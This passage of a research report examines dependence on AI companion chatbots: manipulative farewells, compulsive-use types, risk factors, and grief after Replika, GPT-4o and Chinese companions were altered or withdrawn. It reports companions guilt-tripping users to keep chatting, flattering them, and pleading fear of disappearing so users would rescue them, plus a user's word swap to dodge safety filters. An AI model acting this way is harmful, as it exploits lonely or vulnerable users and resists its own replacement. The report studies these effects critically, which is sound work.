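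The study measured what people did in the ten minutes after a manipulative goodbye, not whether they returned later, so these findings don't show that such goodbyes build a habit. The clingiest and most coercive lines also made readers more inclined to quit, so they may drive casual users away. Someone already attached to a companion might react differently and find "I need you" touching.

The curiosity line kept people longest without making readers more likely to quit. De Freitas tells Karpas that people are bad at noticing this kind of manipulation, but readers in his experiment rated the line as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, so they apparently noticed it and didn't much mind. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), a summary of a webinar on the research, adds that curiosity has less effect on people who perceive manipulative intent.

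### Three kinds of compulsive use

Different features seem to matter to different people. Shen and colleagues identified three types of chatbot addiction in their Reddit data and looked for the features behind each.

| Type | Posts and comments | What people kept returning for | Design features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escapist roleplay | 125 | Fictional worlds and admired characters | Customisation, several chats at once |
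| Pseudosocial companion | 86 | Romance, friendship or free "therapy" | Agreeableness, emotional appeals from a humanlike chatbot |
| Epistemic rabbit hole | 13 | Answers to one question after another | Instant answers |

The other 110 entries didn't clearly fit a type. The researchers argue that all three types share what they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which people can get exactly what they want with very little effort.

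Roleplay was more common than companionship, so a lot of compulsive use may involve no attachment to a particular chatbot. But the numbers depend on which forums the team searched, and many of the people quoted used Character.AI, where roleplay is a main attraction. The counts for design features are also low, partly because people seldom analyse an app's design when they describe losing control of their use.

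The activities people replaced the chatbot with suggest what they had been getting from it. Roleplayers described hobbies or other creative outlets, such as writing stories, as helpful in 18 of the 19 reports that mentioned them. Spending time with other people helped all four of the companion users who reported trying it and none of the three roleplayers. These numbers are tiny, and people who have successfully quit may be more willing to post advice, but the pattern makes sense because someone who misses an unfinished story may not find time with friends a good substitute.

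Shen and colleagues also looked for tolerance, the need for more of something to get the same effect. They saw little sign that people needed ever longer chats. More often, people opened additional conversations or began using the chatbot for new purposes, including emotional support. This fits the idea that practical use can lead to companionship, although the team didn't follow anyone over time.

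### Is a returning user satisfied or trapped?

Companion apps make money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases. De Freitas and colleagues point out that all three reward companies for keeping people engaged. In the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Companions Trap Users Through Addictive Design*, the law professor Claire Boine discusses how apps that are free to start can foster dependency.

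But the incentive to prolong chats depends on how an app makes money. An app that shows adverts can earn more from each extra minute. An app that charges a fixed subscription has to pay for the computing behind a longer chat, and gains mainly if the user renews. A guilt-inducing goodbye that adds about 26 seconds to a chat but makes people want to leave the app could therefore be bad business for a subscription app.

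The farewell audit allows a rough test of the commercial explanation. Flourish sold no paid extras and produced no manipulative goodbyes, which fits this explanation. But Chai and Talkie both carried adverts and sold extras, and their rates of manipulative goodbyes were 13.5% and 57% respectively. A company's business model may encourage manipulation, but it doesn't determine how much users encounter.

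People also go back to things that are good for them. De Freitas's earlier research found that companion chatbots made people less lonely, and a lonely person who returns for that relief may be making a sensible choice. You can't tell this person from someone who keeps deleting and reinstalling the app by counting visits. Shen and colleagues found symptoms in 197 posts and comments, 45 of which described failed attempts to cut down. Such attempts are much better evidence of harmful dependence than hours of use.

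Many companion apps have long sessions but lose a lot of their users over time, according to De Freitas and colleagues, which wouldn't happen if their features trapped most people. The same features could still make it very hard for a minority to leave, and this wouldn't show up in an average retention figure. Companies could learn more by asking users the next day whether they were glad they had stayed, or by offering a switch that turns off missions and notifications and seeing who uses it.

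### Complaints about Replika's marketing and design

In January 2025, three US advocacy groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to investigate Luka (Chow, 2025, *AI App Replika Accused of Deceptive Marketing*, *Time*). The groups allege that Luka's advertising targets vulnerable people and that its marketing and product design are deceptive (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025, *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint*).

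Encode, one of the three, calls Replika "a manipulative platform engineered to exploit users for their time, money, and personal data". Encode's announcement of the complaint also criticises premium features such as deeper romantic relationships and intimate images on demand. These are campaigners' allegations, and the complaint is a request for an investigation, not a finding that Luka broke the law.

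In a broader complaint from June 2025, Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), 22 organisations asked for an investigation of therapist characters on platforms including Character.AI. "Therapist" is another relationship label, and it may encourage people to return regularly, as they would to a real therapist, and to trust advice from a character with no qualifications.

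In an interview with Rödder (2026), *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One*, Kuyda answers Replika's critics and argues that industry standards, rather than lawmakers, should guide how such apps develop. De Freitas is less confident that companies will restrain themselves, and tells Karpas that an app with an incentive to manipulate people will probably do so unless its users notice and leave. A standard for how apps respond to goodbyes would at least be easy to check, since outsiders could repeat his team's audit with 200 conversations per app.

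## Which people and circumstances make reliance more likely?

Lonely people are more likely than others to turn to a chatbot for company and to have trouble controlling their use. But loneliness only weakly predicts reliance, because many lonely people use chatbots lightly and some sociable people have just as much trouble stopping. The evidence on social anxiety, personal crises and other risk factors is even more limited.

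The same chatbot can affect two people differently because they interpret it differently. Fabes and colleagues summarise a theory that people who lack contact with others more readily see human qualities in a machine. For example, a lonely man who gets the message "I was thinking about you today" may feel that somebody cares, while his sociable sister may dismiss it as a line from a program. The theory fits Guingrich and Graziano's Replika trial, in which people with a stronger desire for company saw the chatbot as more human. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, argues that the effects depend on personal vulnerability and on whether the use is practical or emotional.

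### Loneliness

Among the 404 regular companion users mentioned earlier, lonelier people scored higher on problematic use but apparently didn't chat much more than others (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025, *Chatbot Companionship*). The correlation between loneliness and problematic use was 0.36, so differences in loneliness account for about 13% of the differences in problematic use. Loneliness was much more weakly correlated with how long people chatted (0.10) and had no clear link with how often.

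That survey took place only once, so it can't show which came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed 2,149 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia for a year. Every four months, participants reported how emotionally isolated they had felt and how often they had used a chatbot socially, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 26% to 30% of them described some social use at each survey.

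People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to report more social chatbot use in the next, and people whose use had increased tended to feel more isolated four months later. Isolation and chatbot use could therefore reinforce each other.

Daniel, the nurse who moved to a new city, shows how such a loop could turn occasional use into a habit. In March he feels isolated and starts chatting more in the evenings. By July he has skipped several quiz nights with colleagues because the chat is easier, and they have stopped inviting him. By November he has more empty evenings and fewer people to ring, and he opens the app whenever an evening is empty rather than only after a bad shift.

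Even if isolation and chatbot use increase each other, the effect could be too weak to make many people dependent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a one-point rise in isolation leads to 0.2 points more chatbot use four months later, and that a one-point rise in use leads to 0.2 points more isolation four months after that. The original rise then adds only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 points of isolation after eight months. This would make a lonely spell slightly worse, but most people's isolation wouldn't keep growing. Average social use didn't change significantly during the year, which suggests that the effect is weak or that it escalates in only a few people.

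Other causes could produce the same pattern. If Daniel's closest friend is gradually withdrawing from him, he may chat more straight away but feel the full loss only months later, even if the chatbot does him no harm. Depression that worsens over a year could have the same effect. Each survey also asked about the previous four months, so the order of events within that period is unclear. Only 979 people completed all four surveys.

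The loop also appeared with only one of the two measures, a single question about emotional isolation. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict feeling less connected. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn attributes the difference to people's general sense of connection being more stable and so harder to shift. That is reasonable, but a chance result on one measure would produce a similar pattern. The researchers call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

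A four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, run by the economic research network CESifo, gives some support to the uncertain half of the loop, in which chatting makes people lonelier. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that this may happen even when people enjoy the conversation. The smaller trials described earlier found no clear effect of a chatbot on loneliness, but an experiment this large can detect much smaller effects. An effect too small for those trials to detect may also make little difference to a typical user.

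It is still unclear whether chatbots help people who are severely lonely. Dunn compares them to potato chips, which are a poor replacement for meals but fine for someone who is starving and has nothing else.

### Few close contacts

People can feel lonely with many friends or content with few, so the number of contacts needs to be studied separately from loneliness. In the survey of 404 users, people with smaller social networks were lonelier. If chatbots made people lonely by crowding out their friends, those who chatted longer should also have had smaller networks, but Liu and colleagues found almost no sign of this. Network size accounted for 0.0007 standard deviations of the link between chat length and loneliness, which is effectively zero.

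On Character.AI, people who used chatbots heavily for company tended to have lower wellbeing, particularly if they had little human support. In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, Zhang, one of the researchers, calls AI companionship a "social snack" because it relieves loneliness briefly without providing what people need in the long run.

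In Guangzhou, by contrast, older people who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who didn't, and the difference was larger among people with few human connections. But *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* also found that users who were more emotionally dependent were lonelier. Light use may help isolated people, while dependence may make them lonelier. It may also be that people who found the chatbot disappointing had already stopped using it, leaving mostly satisfied users in the comparison.

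Isolation may raise the risk of reliance, but most companion users don't seem to be cut off from other people. In *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) surveyed 666 adults in China, recruited through online communities for AI companions. About 71% saw family or friends face to face at least three days a week, and 12% did so zero days a week.

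### Social anxiety and anxious attachment

People with social anxiety fear that others will judge or reject them, so a chatbot that does neither is likely to appeal to them. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, which surveyed students three times, proposes that a chatbot may either comfort lonely students or make them lonelier, because easy conversations with it may make conversations with people feel harder.

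A chatbot can also help someone approach other people. In an experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half rehearsed it with an AI, and the other half used the AI for something unrelated. Those who rehearsed were more likely to have the real conversation. The participants weren't chosen for being anxious. In the survey of 404 users, one autistic respondent similarly said that practising with chatbots had helped with social interaction.

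People with *anxious attachment* worry about being abandoned and want frequent reassurance, which chatbots can supply without limit. A PsyPost article mentioned earlier reports that these people are more vulnerable to problematic AI use. The questionnaires may account for some of this link, since people who say they need a lot of reassurance from a partner will probably say the same about a chatbot.

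The survey of 666 Chinese users included attachment anxiety only as an exploratory measure. Its main result was that, among people whose psychological needs the chatbot met equally well, those who saw it as one standard deviation more humanlike typically scored 0.39 standard deviations higher on problematic dependence. However, the questions about human likeness covered how well the AI seemed to understand people, and the dependence score also included feeling understood, so the two scores would be related even if seeing a chatbot as humanlike had no effect on dependence.

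Personality and mental health may matter less than these links suggest. In Suh and colleagues' one-year study of problematic AI use, personal traits explained little.

### Personal crises and access to therapy

Many people who grow attached to a chatbot say they had been through a breakup, a bereavement or a move shortly beforehand. But Hedrih reports that in the 12-month study, major life events such as moving house, a breakup or becoming a parent didn't predict an increase in social chatbot use. People who had been through a breakup felt less socially connected four months later but didn't use chatbots more.

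The survey is better evidence than the interviews because it includes people who had a crisis and never turned to a chatbot. But it was conducted every four months, so it could miss someone who leaned on ChatGPT for three weeks after a breakup and then stopped. The result is also an average, so it doesn't rule out a strong effect on people who had nobody else to talk to.

Lack of access to therapy plausibly makes reliance more likely, but there is hardly any direct evidence that it does. A third of the 666 Chinese users said they mainly used AI companions for psychological support or to confide, but this doesn't show that they had tried to get therapy. In posts about chatbots, people who were probably teenagers described parents who were unavailable and professional help that was hard to arrange while a problem was happening. Some of them valued not having to wait for an appointment or ask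 permission.

A clinic with a waiting list could test whether delays in getting care make people rely more on chatbots. It could ask everyone on the list how much they rely on chatbots, then ask again after some have had appointments and others have waited for months. If chance or staffing largely decides who waits, a greater increase in reliance among those still waiting would suggest that the delay contributed to it.

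### Seven types of companion chatbot user

Liu and colleagues also sorted their 404 users into seven types. They combined answers about personality, loneliness, relationships and chatbot use into ten scores, then had a computer put each person in the group whose average profile was closest to theirs. The researchers chose the number of groups and named them afterwards. (They published the peer-reviewed version as *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*.)

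The table shows two of the reasons people had for starting. Each percentage is a share of all the reasons a group ticked, so it is lower than the share of people in that group who ticked that reason.

| Type | Share of users | Loneliness | Began for fun | Began from curiosity about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate | 23.0% | Low | 25.5% | 32.4% |
| Fulfilled dependent | 18.3% | Below average | 25.7% | 24.8% |
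| Lonely light | 14.6% | Above average | 26.9% | 29.4% |
| Lonely moderate | 13.6% | High | 25.7% (doubtful) | 24.8% (doubtful) |
| AI-wary light | 11.9% | Low | 32.4% | 41.2% |
| Socially challenged frequent | 10.9% | High | 24.8% | 32.5% |
| Disengaged light | 7.7% | Average | 25.0% | 33.8% |

The most surprising group, the "fulfilled dependent" users, were outgoing and less lonely than average, but they had the longest chats. Their problematic use scores were similar to those of the lonely moderate users and higher than those of every other type. They said chatbots had made talking to people easier and more enjoyable, but that they had also become less interested in doing it. One had only wanted to mess around with characters, but found that "you do kind of fall into the rabbit hole" of venting about personal experiences.

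The researchers call this group "dependent" on the basis of long chats and a short questionnaire adapted from one on problematic internet use, so the label doesn't mean that these people would be distraught without the chatbot.

The percentages for why lonely moderate users started using chatbots are doubtful because they match those for the dependent users to two decimal places. The two types also have identical figures for favourite chatbots and conversation topics, so this is probably a copying error. The percentages for starting motives fit a total of 222 ticked reasons, which would be three each for the 74 dependent users or about four each for the 55 lonely moderate users. Every other type averaged between two and three, so the figures probably belong to the dependent users. Subtracting the other groups from the survey's totals then gives the lonely moderate users about 26% for fun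 and 30% for curiosity.

People's reasons for starting to use a companion chatbot poorly predict whether they become dependent on it. Fun made up about a quarter of the reasons in almost every user type. Roughly three quarters of dependent users ticked curiosity, compared with 86% of well-adjusted users.

Starting to use a companion chatbot out of loneliness is a better sign that someone is lonely than that they have trouble stopping. Loneliness made up 21% of the reasons given by lonely light users, which means more than half of them selected it, and only 4% of those given by AI-wary users. But the lonely light users scored lower on problematic use than the dependent users, whose three main reasons for starting didn't include loneliness.

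Liu and colleagues say that only 12% of participants first came for companionship, but this figure is also a share of all the reasons ticked, not of participants. About a third of participants ticked companionship, compared with about 82% who ticked curiosity. Loneliness was therefore a more common reason for starting than the published figure suggests.

These types are only a rough guide. A standard check measures how much closer people are to their own group than to the nearest other one, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was −0.04, so a typical user fitted another type about as well as their own. The survey also ran only once and included only current users, so a lonely light user might have been dependent six months earlier.

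### Teenagers

Teenagers may be more vulnerable because they are still learning how to handle conflict and closeness with other people. They may also want support without involving their parents. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, September 2026) presents the largest collection of accounts on this subject described in this report. The researchers searched 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities for terms related to attachment and overuse, then used a language model to pick out posts probably written by someone aged 13 to 17. The final set contained 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts.

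In these accounts, dependence meant both using the chatbot often and giving up other things for it. One user was on it almost every day and neglected sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another kept choosing the chatbot over revising for upcoming exams. A third did well in several hard classes but took no pleasure in it, because they were still thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke.

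Friendships and romances suffered less obviously. One user said the chatbot provided most of what they wanted, which made it harder for real people to meet their expectations. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because doing so seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew it wasn't real. But a third practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and gained the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. The same kind of roleplay can therefore lead a teenager towards other people or away from them.

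About 44% of the posts contributed to a theme on the costs of dependence, such as guilt, stigma, trouble at school and loss of control. This figure doesn't show how many teenagers have these problems, because the researchers' search favoured posts that combined attachment with distress or social difficulties. Their instructions for choosing quotations also gave priority to dependence and trouble stopping. Teenagers who enjoy chatbots without such problems have little reason to post about it, and the search would probably have missed their posts if they did.

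Nobody verified the writers' ages. The model inferred them from clues such as mentions of parents, teachers and exams, so some posts may have come from adults. The study had no adult comparison group, so it can't show that teenagers are more vulnerable than adults. It also can't show that the chatbot caused the lost sleep, since teenagers who already lie awake worrying have more time to chat at night.

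### Stigma, secrecy and online communities

Some of the writers feared that other people would consider them morally inferior for using an AI companion, and one felt they had turned against the person they wanted to be. Namvarpour and colleagues count this shame among the costs of dependence, but it could also make dependence worse. A girl who hides her chats from her friends can't ask them whether she is overdoing it, and they won't notice if the chatbot starts to replace them. She may also be able to talk about her shame only with the chatbot.

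Stigma probably puts some people off chatbots altogether, so overall it could either increase or reduce reliance. Secrecy may also result from heavy use, since someone who chats for five hours a night has more to hide than someone who chats for ten minutes. Researchers could ask new users whether they would tell a friend about the chatbot, then check whether those who wouldn't are more reliant a year later.

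In online communities, people who keep their chatbot use secret can talk about it with others who won't laugh at them, and those with few friends may make some there. Yuan, Cheng and Duan (2024), in *Impact of media dependence*, mention a group called "Man–machine Love" on the Chinese platform Douban, with more than 9,600 members. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and wellbeing, describes a Reddit community about AI companions with over two million members.

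These communities may also make deeper use seem normal. A man who talks to his chatbot twice a week might join a forum to ask about a technical fault and find members celebrating anniversaries with theirs. He may stop worrying about his own use, or try a romantic setting he wouldn't otherwise have considered. He may also find advice on quitting, which people post in some of these communities.

People usually join a forum after they have become interested in a companion, so it is hard to tell how much forums increase use and how much they attract people who are already becoming attached. Researchers could follow new users from their first week and record when they join a forum. If their use rises only after they join, the forum may be contributing to it, but if it was already rising, they probably joined because they were becoming attached.

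## What do users' reactions to a changed or withdrawn chatbot reveal?

When a company changes or withdraws a chatbot, some of its users grieve. Their grief is good evidence that they were attached to the chatbot, but weaker evidence that they were dependent on it. It is almost no help in estimating how many people are attached or dependent.

People often can't tell how much they rely on something that is always available. Daniel, the nurse, might sincerely tell a researcher that he could do without his evening chats, and learn otherwise only when the app stopped working. A withdrawal can therefore test for both attachment and dependence. The British trial measured sadness at parting after only a month, whereas a withdrawal affects people who may have used the chatbot for years.

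A company's decision also affects all its users at once. A breakup might explain why one user is upset, but not why thousands are upset in the same week.

### Replika and the Italian order

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data immediately, as De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) recount in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. The authority cited reports that minors could reach sexually inappropriate content in the app. It gave the company 20 days to comply and threatened a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue.

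Luka strengthened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay everywhere, not only in Italy. Erotic roleplay had been part of a subscription that cost $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life. Replikas that used to respond in kind to sexual advances now replied "let's change the subject". Subscribers reportedly didn't know why the change had happened or how long it would last. Some described it as sexual rejection or heartbreak, and moderators of the Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

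On 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February go back to their original Replika, including the erotic roleplay. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that Italy fined the company €5 million in 2025 and that the app is still banned there.

### Before and after the update

De Freitas and his co-authors compared Reddit posts from before and after the change. The final version of their study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, adds a second case, OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. It covers 54,861 posts from forums about the two products, written in the 30 days before and after each update. The table gives the figures Boles reports.

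| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing the chatbot that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. The larger rise among Replika users fits the app's focus on intimacy, but the updates were also very different. Luka removed a feature without warning, while OpenAI changed the model's manner with GPT-5, which it had advertised in advance.

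The 2024 version covers only Replika, with 12,793 posts from January and February 2023. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after the removal of erotic roleplay. By comparison, it fell by about 1 point around the same date in 2022, when nothing comparable happened, and by 4 points after an ordinary Replika update in June 2023. Neither the time of year nor a general dislike of updates can easily explain the rise.

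The size of the rise is less certain. In both versions, about 38% of posts were negative after the update, but the share before it was about a quarter in the 2024 version and 13% in the final one. The rise therefore depends a good deal on how the team collected or classified the earlier posts. The number of posts also quadrupled, from 93 to 374 a day. Many of the people who complained in February may have written little or nothing in January, so the figures don't show how far any one person's mood fell.

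Software sorted the posts by emotion, and the researchers checked 100 that it had labelled as sad. Of these, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, 60 linked it to changes in the user's Replika, and 40 described losing their Replika altogether. The posts do show real grief, but a count based on the software's labels alone would overstate how common it was.

The number of posts that mentioned mental health rose from 4 to 63, which was still only 0.65% of all posts after the update. The 20% in the table is much higher mainly because it is a share of only the posts that expressed loss. These mentions also aren't diagnoses. De Freitas and colleagues read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious problems such as depression and found that only 34 explicitly described a mental health struggle.

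Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321, about five times the number that mentioned mental health.

### Would any unwelcome change have hurt as much?

To separate mourning from ordinary disappointment, the team asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things for ever. The users expected to be about as disappointed by losing their favourite app as by losing Replika (75 out of 100 for both). But they expected to mourn Replika more than any of the other products (64, compared with 47 for a favourite brand). Only a pet scored higher, at 75. Replika's chief executive had helped recruit the participants through the company's own channels, so they were probably fonder of it than most users.

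Two experiments then asked users of various companion apps to imagine an update. The researchers chose at random which update each person read about.

| Imagined update | Expected mourning (0–100) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment (320 people)** | |
| Companion stays the same | 8 |
| Companion stays the same, with an option to go back | 16 |
| Companion turns cold and rejects the user | 51 |
| Companion turns cold, with an option to go back | 39 |
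| **Second experiment (302 people)** | |
| Companion stays the same | 14 |
| Companion understands language better | 21 |
| Companion can also talk to thousands of others and love hundreds of them | 40 |

In the second experiment, people agreed that both updates made the companion more capable, but they expected to mourn much more after the update that also let it love other people. De Freitas and colleagues explain this by *identity discontinuity*, the feeling that the companion is no longer the same one. Users may feel this loss even when the account, name and face stay the same.

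The option to go back to the earlier version helped, but people still expected to mourn far more than if the companion had not changed. When the companion stayed the same, the option even made them slightly uneasy, perhaps because they suspected a hidden change.

Most people in the first experiment had no subscription, so a wasted fee can't explain much of their answers. However, they were guessing how they would feel, and people who only imagine a loss don't get to discover that they can cope with it.

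### Users who felt that Replika needed them

Distress over changes to Replika began well before 2023. For *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) searched the app's Reddit forum for words connected with mental health. They analysed 582 posts by 500 usernames, from June 2017 to April 2021. Harmful or negative experiences appeared in 218 posts and positive ones in 144.

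Their central finding concerns what they call *role-taking*, which means considering what a partner wants when deciding what to do. Users felt that Replika had its own needs and emotions, and that they had to look after it. One worried about becoming addicted, but also felt guilty for not chatting enough and imagined the Replika waiting by the phone. Another said their Replika "began to cry" when told it would be deleted. The user deleted it anyway, then asked the forum how to deal with the guilt.

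People who depend on a phone or a game don't usually feel that it needs them. The Tamagotchi is a partial exception, though it couldn't tell its owners in words how much it missed them. A woman may be unable to stop playing a puzzle game at two in the morning, but she doesn't think the game will be lonely without her. With Replika, she might keep going partly because stopping seems cruel. A daily time limit could help her with the game but make her feel worse about Replika. Laestadius and colleagues suggest that help for such users may need to resemble help for people in unhealthy relationships more than treatment for internet dependence.

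Role-taking also explains why some people kept using the chatbot when it upset them. Users described Replikas that were clingy, said they were depressed or talked about harming themselves. A casual user could close the app, but one user couldn't delete their Replika because it was their best friend. They also felt "extreme guilt" for having "raised" a depressed Replika through their own negativity.

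Laestadius and colleagues call this emotional dependence, which they define as an excessive attachment that continues despite dissatisfaction or harm. That definition is partly about problematic use, but some posts also describe distress at losing access. Posts from upset users increased after every major software update. Until they read the forum, one user who hadn't heard about an update thought that "even their Replika" hated them.

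The worst disruption came in late 2020, when, according to users, Luka moved many free features into the paid plan. Several who couldn't afford it said they were struggling emotionally, and some mentioned self-harm or suicidal thoughts. One user described crying themselves to sleep over losing the only friend who would never leave. These posts are some of the best evidence of dependence, because users who had paid nothing could not have been complaining to get a refund. But many of them were already lonely or unwell, and searching for words such as "depressed" and "suicidal" was bound to find the people who were suffering most.

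### When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The new model was reportedly colder and less inclined to flatter. OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good in February 2026, according to *Abrupt Termination*, an essay by a clinician. The essay quotes a Reddit user who found the loss no less painful than grieving for people, and reports that many found the change abrupt even though OpenAI had given notice.

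In *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) studied how people with ChatGPT companions coped with such changes. They used the same 13 interviews as *Large Language Lovers*, along with 43 survey responses and 41,867 posts and comments from the Reddit forum about AI partners.

About a third of the forum's discussion concerned model changes or ways of dealing with them. The forum's tone grew slightly more positive until GPT-5 came out, changed only a little at the release, and then grew slightly more negative. But the sample, collected late in 2025, combined the forum's highest-ranked posts of all time with its newest ones. The older part of the sample therefore probably contains more highly ranked posts, which could account for some of the shift.

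Users worked hard to get their companions back. Many kept documents recording the companion's personality and the history of the relationship. They repeated "anchor" phrases that seemed to bring back the old manner. One person wrote "glow" instead of "love" to avoid triggering safety restrictions. Others copied their records to Claude, Grok, Gemini or a model on their own computer. One said her companion still told her the same things on Grok, "maybe a little less poetic".

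Users' efforts to keep a companion by moving it to another service are strong evidence of attachment, since few people would do as much for ordinary software. They are less clearly evidence of dependence. Someone who spends a weekend moving a companion to Grok and then carries on as before has coped with the change, but has also avoided finding out what life would be like without the companion.

Some companions seemed to ask to be rescued. Users reported that their companions panicked or said they were afraid of disappearing, and Lee and colleagues think this probably encouraged people to act. This resembles the role-taking that Replika users described, although the product had a quite different purpose from Replika.

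Not everyone wanted the old model back. One survey respondent thought GPT-5 had made their companion clearer and "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". The researchers found that the disruption rarely ended relationships, but they recruited mainly from companion communities, two months or more after the update. People who had stopped using their companion in August without much concern were therefore unlikely to be in the sample.

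### Companions withdrawn in China

In 2026, users in China faced a series of withdrawals. Five government agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services on 10 April, and the rules took effect on 15 July. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the authorities had identified emotional dependency, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users as risks of companion apps.

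The rules cover services that imitate a human personality and provide sustained emotional interaction. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) summarise the main requirements in *When AI Companions Disappear*:

- Providers must not encourage emotional dependence or addiction that damages users' real relationships.
- They must not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and must provide a special mode for minors with controls for guardians.
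- They must tell users that they are talking to an AI, and remind them after every two hours of continuous use and when they seem to be relying on it too much.
- They must let users copy and delete their chat histories, give notice before closing a service where possible, and handle complaints and appeals.

The ban on virtual partners applies only to minors, but three large general-purpose assistants withdrew their user-created characters for everyone. Tencent's Yuanbao did so on 30 June, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qianwen followed in July. Doubao planned to let users view their old chats until 15 October, while Qianwen told people to save theirs before the shutdown. Maoxiang, Xingye and Zhumengdao, which specialise in companions or roleplay, stayed open with new restrictions. Yuan and colleagues warn that the timing doesn't prove that the rules caused the withdrawals. Some users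 suspected that companies were using the rules as an excuse to drop an unprofitable service.

The team read 89 discussions on rednote, with more than 3,400 comments and replies. Some users kept their old accounts, hoping the companion would return. Others moved its description and chat history to another app, or tried to rebuild it on their own computer, with tools and instructions from strangers. One person found that the moved companion could still talk naturally about their shared past. For another, its manner had changed so much that the move felt like losing a lover twice. A third doubted that copying the memories and character would bring back the same companion.

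This fits De Freitas's idea of identity discontinuity, though here the user had often done the rebuilding. If people had wanted only pleasant conversation, a new character on Xingye would have done just as well. Some accepted a replacement, and one user said goodbye and resolved to rely on themselves. Outside these discussions, Just Security reports that some parents who had worried about their small children's heavy use were relieved.

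The discussions can't show how common each reaction was. Of the 120 posts the researchers selected, 31 had disappeared before the comments were collected, including 14 of the 34 written after the shutdown. The data also end on 10 August, less than four weeks after the rules took effect, so they can't show who was still grieving in the autumn.

### How consistent are the findings?

Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies for *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*. People using different apps in different countries described distress, loneliness and grief after an update, a new filter or a shutdown, often in terms of death or murder. The reviewers rated 13 of the studies high-quality.

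The agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them aren't independent. Replika was the most studied app, and several teams relied on posts from online communities. The reviewers also searched for words such as "grief", "loss" and "distress" and excluded studies that didn't deal with dependency or grief, so research on users who hardly noticed an update would rarely have qualified. They included only open-access papers. Some of the 14 studies didn't involve an actual disruption.

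None of this casts doubt on the grief. But the reports of depression, anxiety and withdrawal come largely from what people wrote or told interviewers, not from clinical assessments, and Alcívar Ponce and colleagues conclude only that disruption and distress are associated. They also found that the loss was a turning point for some people, who regained some self-control or began spending more time with other people.

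Reactions vary partly because people understand the same event differently. In *“Death” of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) analysed discussions in companion communities and found that responses depended on whom users held responsible, how final the loss seemed and how human they considered the companion. A user who believes the old model has gone for ever may mourn it, while one who expects it back next month may look for a workaround in the meantime.

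### Why grief and anger don't prove dependence

The people who post are probably among the most upset. The 12,793 Replika posts came from 3,784 users, and De Freitas and colleagues put the app's active users at 2.5 million, so only about one active user in 660 appears in the data. The others may have been heartbroken in private, mildly irritated or unaware that anything had happened. De Freitas tells Boles that he expects a weaker version of the same reaction in the average user. That is plausible, but his team can't test it with these posts.

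Grief can also follow the loss of something good. People in the mourning survey expected to grieve more for a pet than for Replika, and we don't normally take grief for a pet as a sign of unhealthy dependence. De Freitas says that attachment to an AI isn't a problem in itself, and that the danger lies in giving a company the power to hurt its users. Someone can miss a companion chatbot badly for a month and still work, sleep and see friends.

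Anger is even weaker evidence of dependence. A man who paid $299.99 for a lifetime subscription and lost the main feature he wanted has a reasonable complaint, whatever he feels about his Replika. The loss in 2023 was also especially hurtful because the chatbot turned him down, and rejection can hurt even when it comes from someone we could easily live without.

A study of the protest over GPT-4o suggests that users' grief and anger had different sources and that most of the protest wasn't about grief, though the sample was small. Posts that complained more strongly of a forced switch were more likely to demand rights and choice, but no more likely to express grief or attachment, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. The rate of grief and attachment was 13.6%, 17.1% and 12.9% across the three levels of complaint. If grief were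 just a dramatic way of objecting to a forced switch, it should have risen with the complaints.

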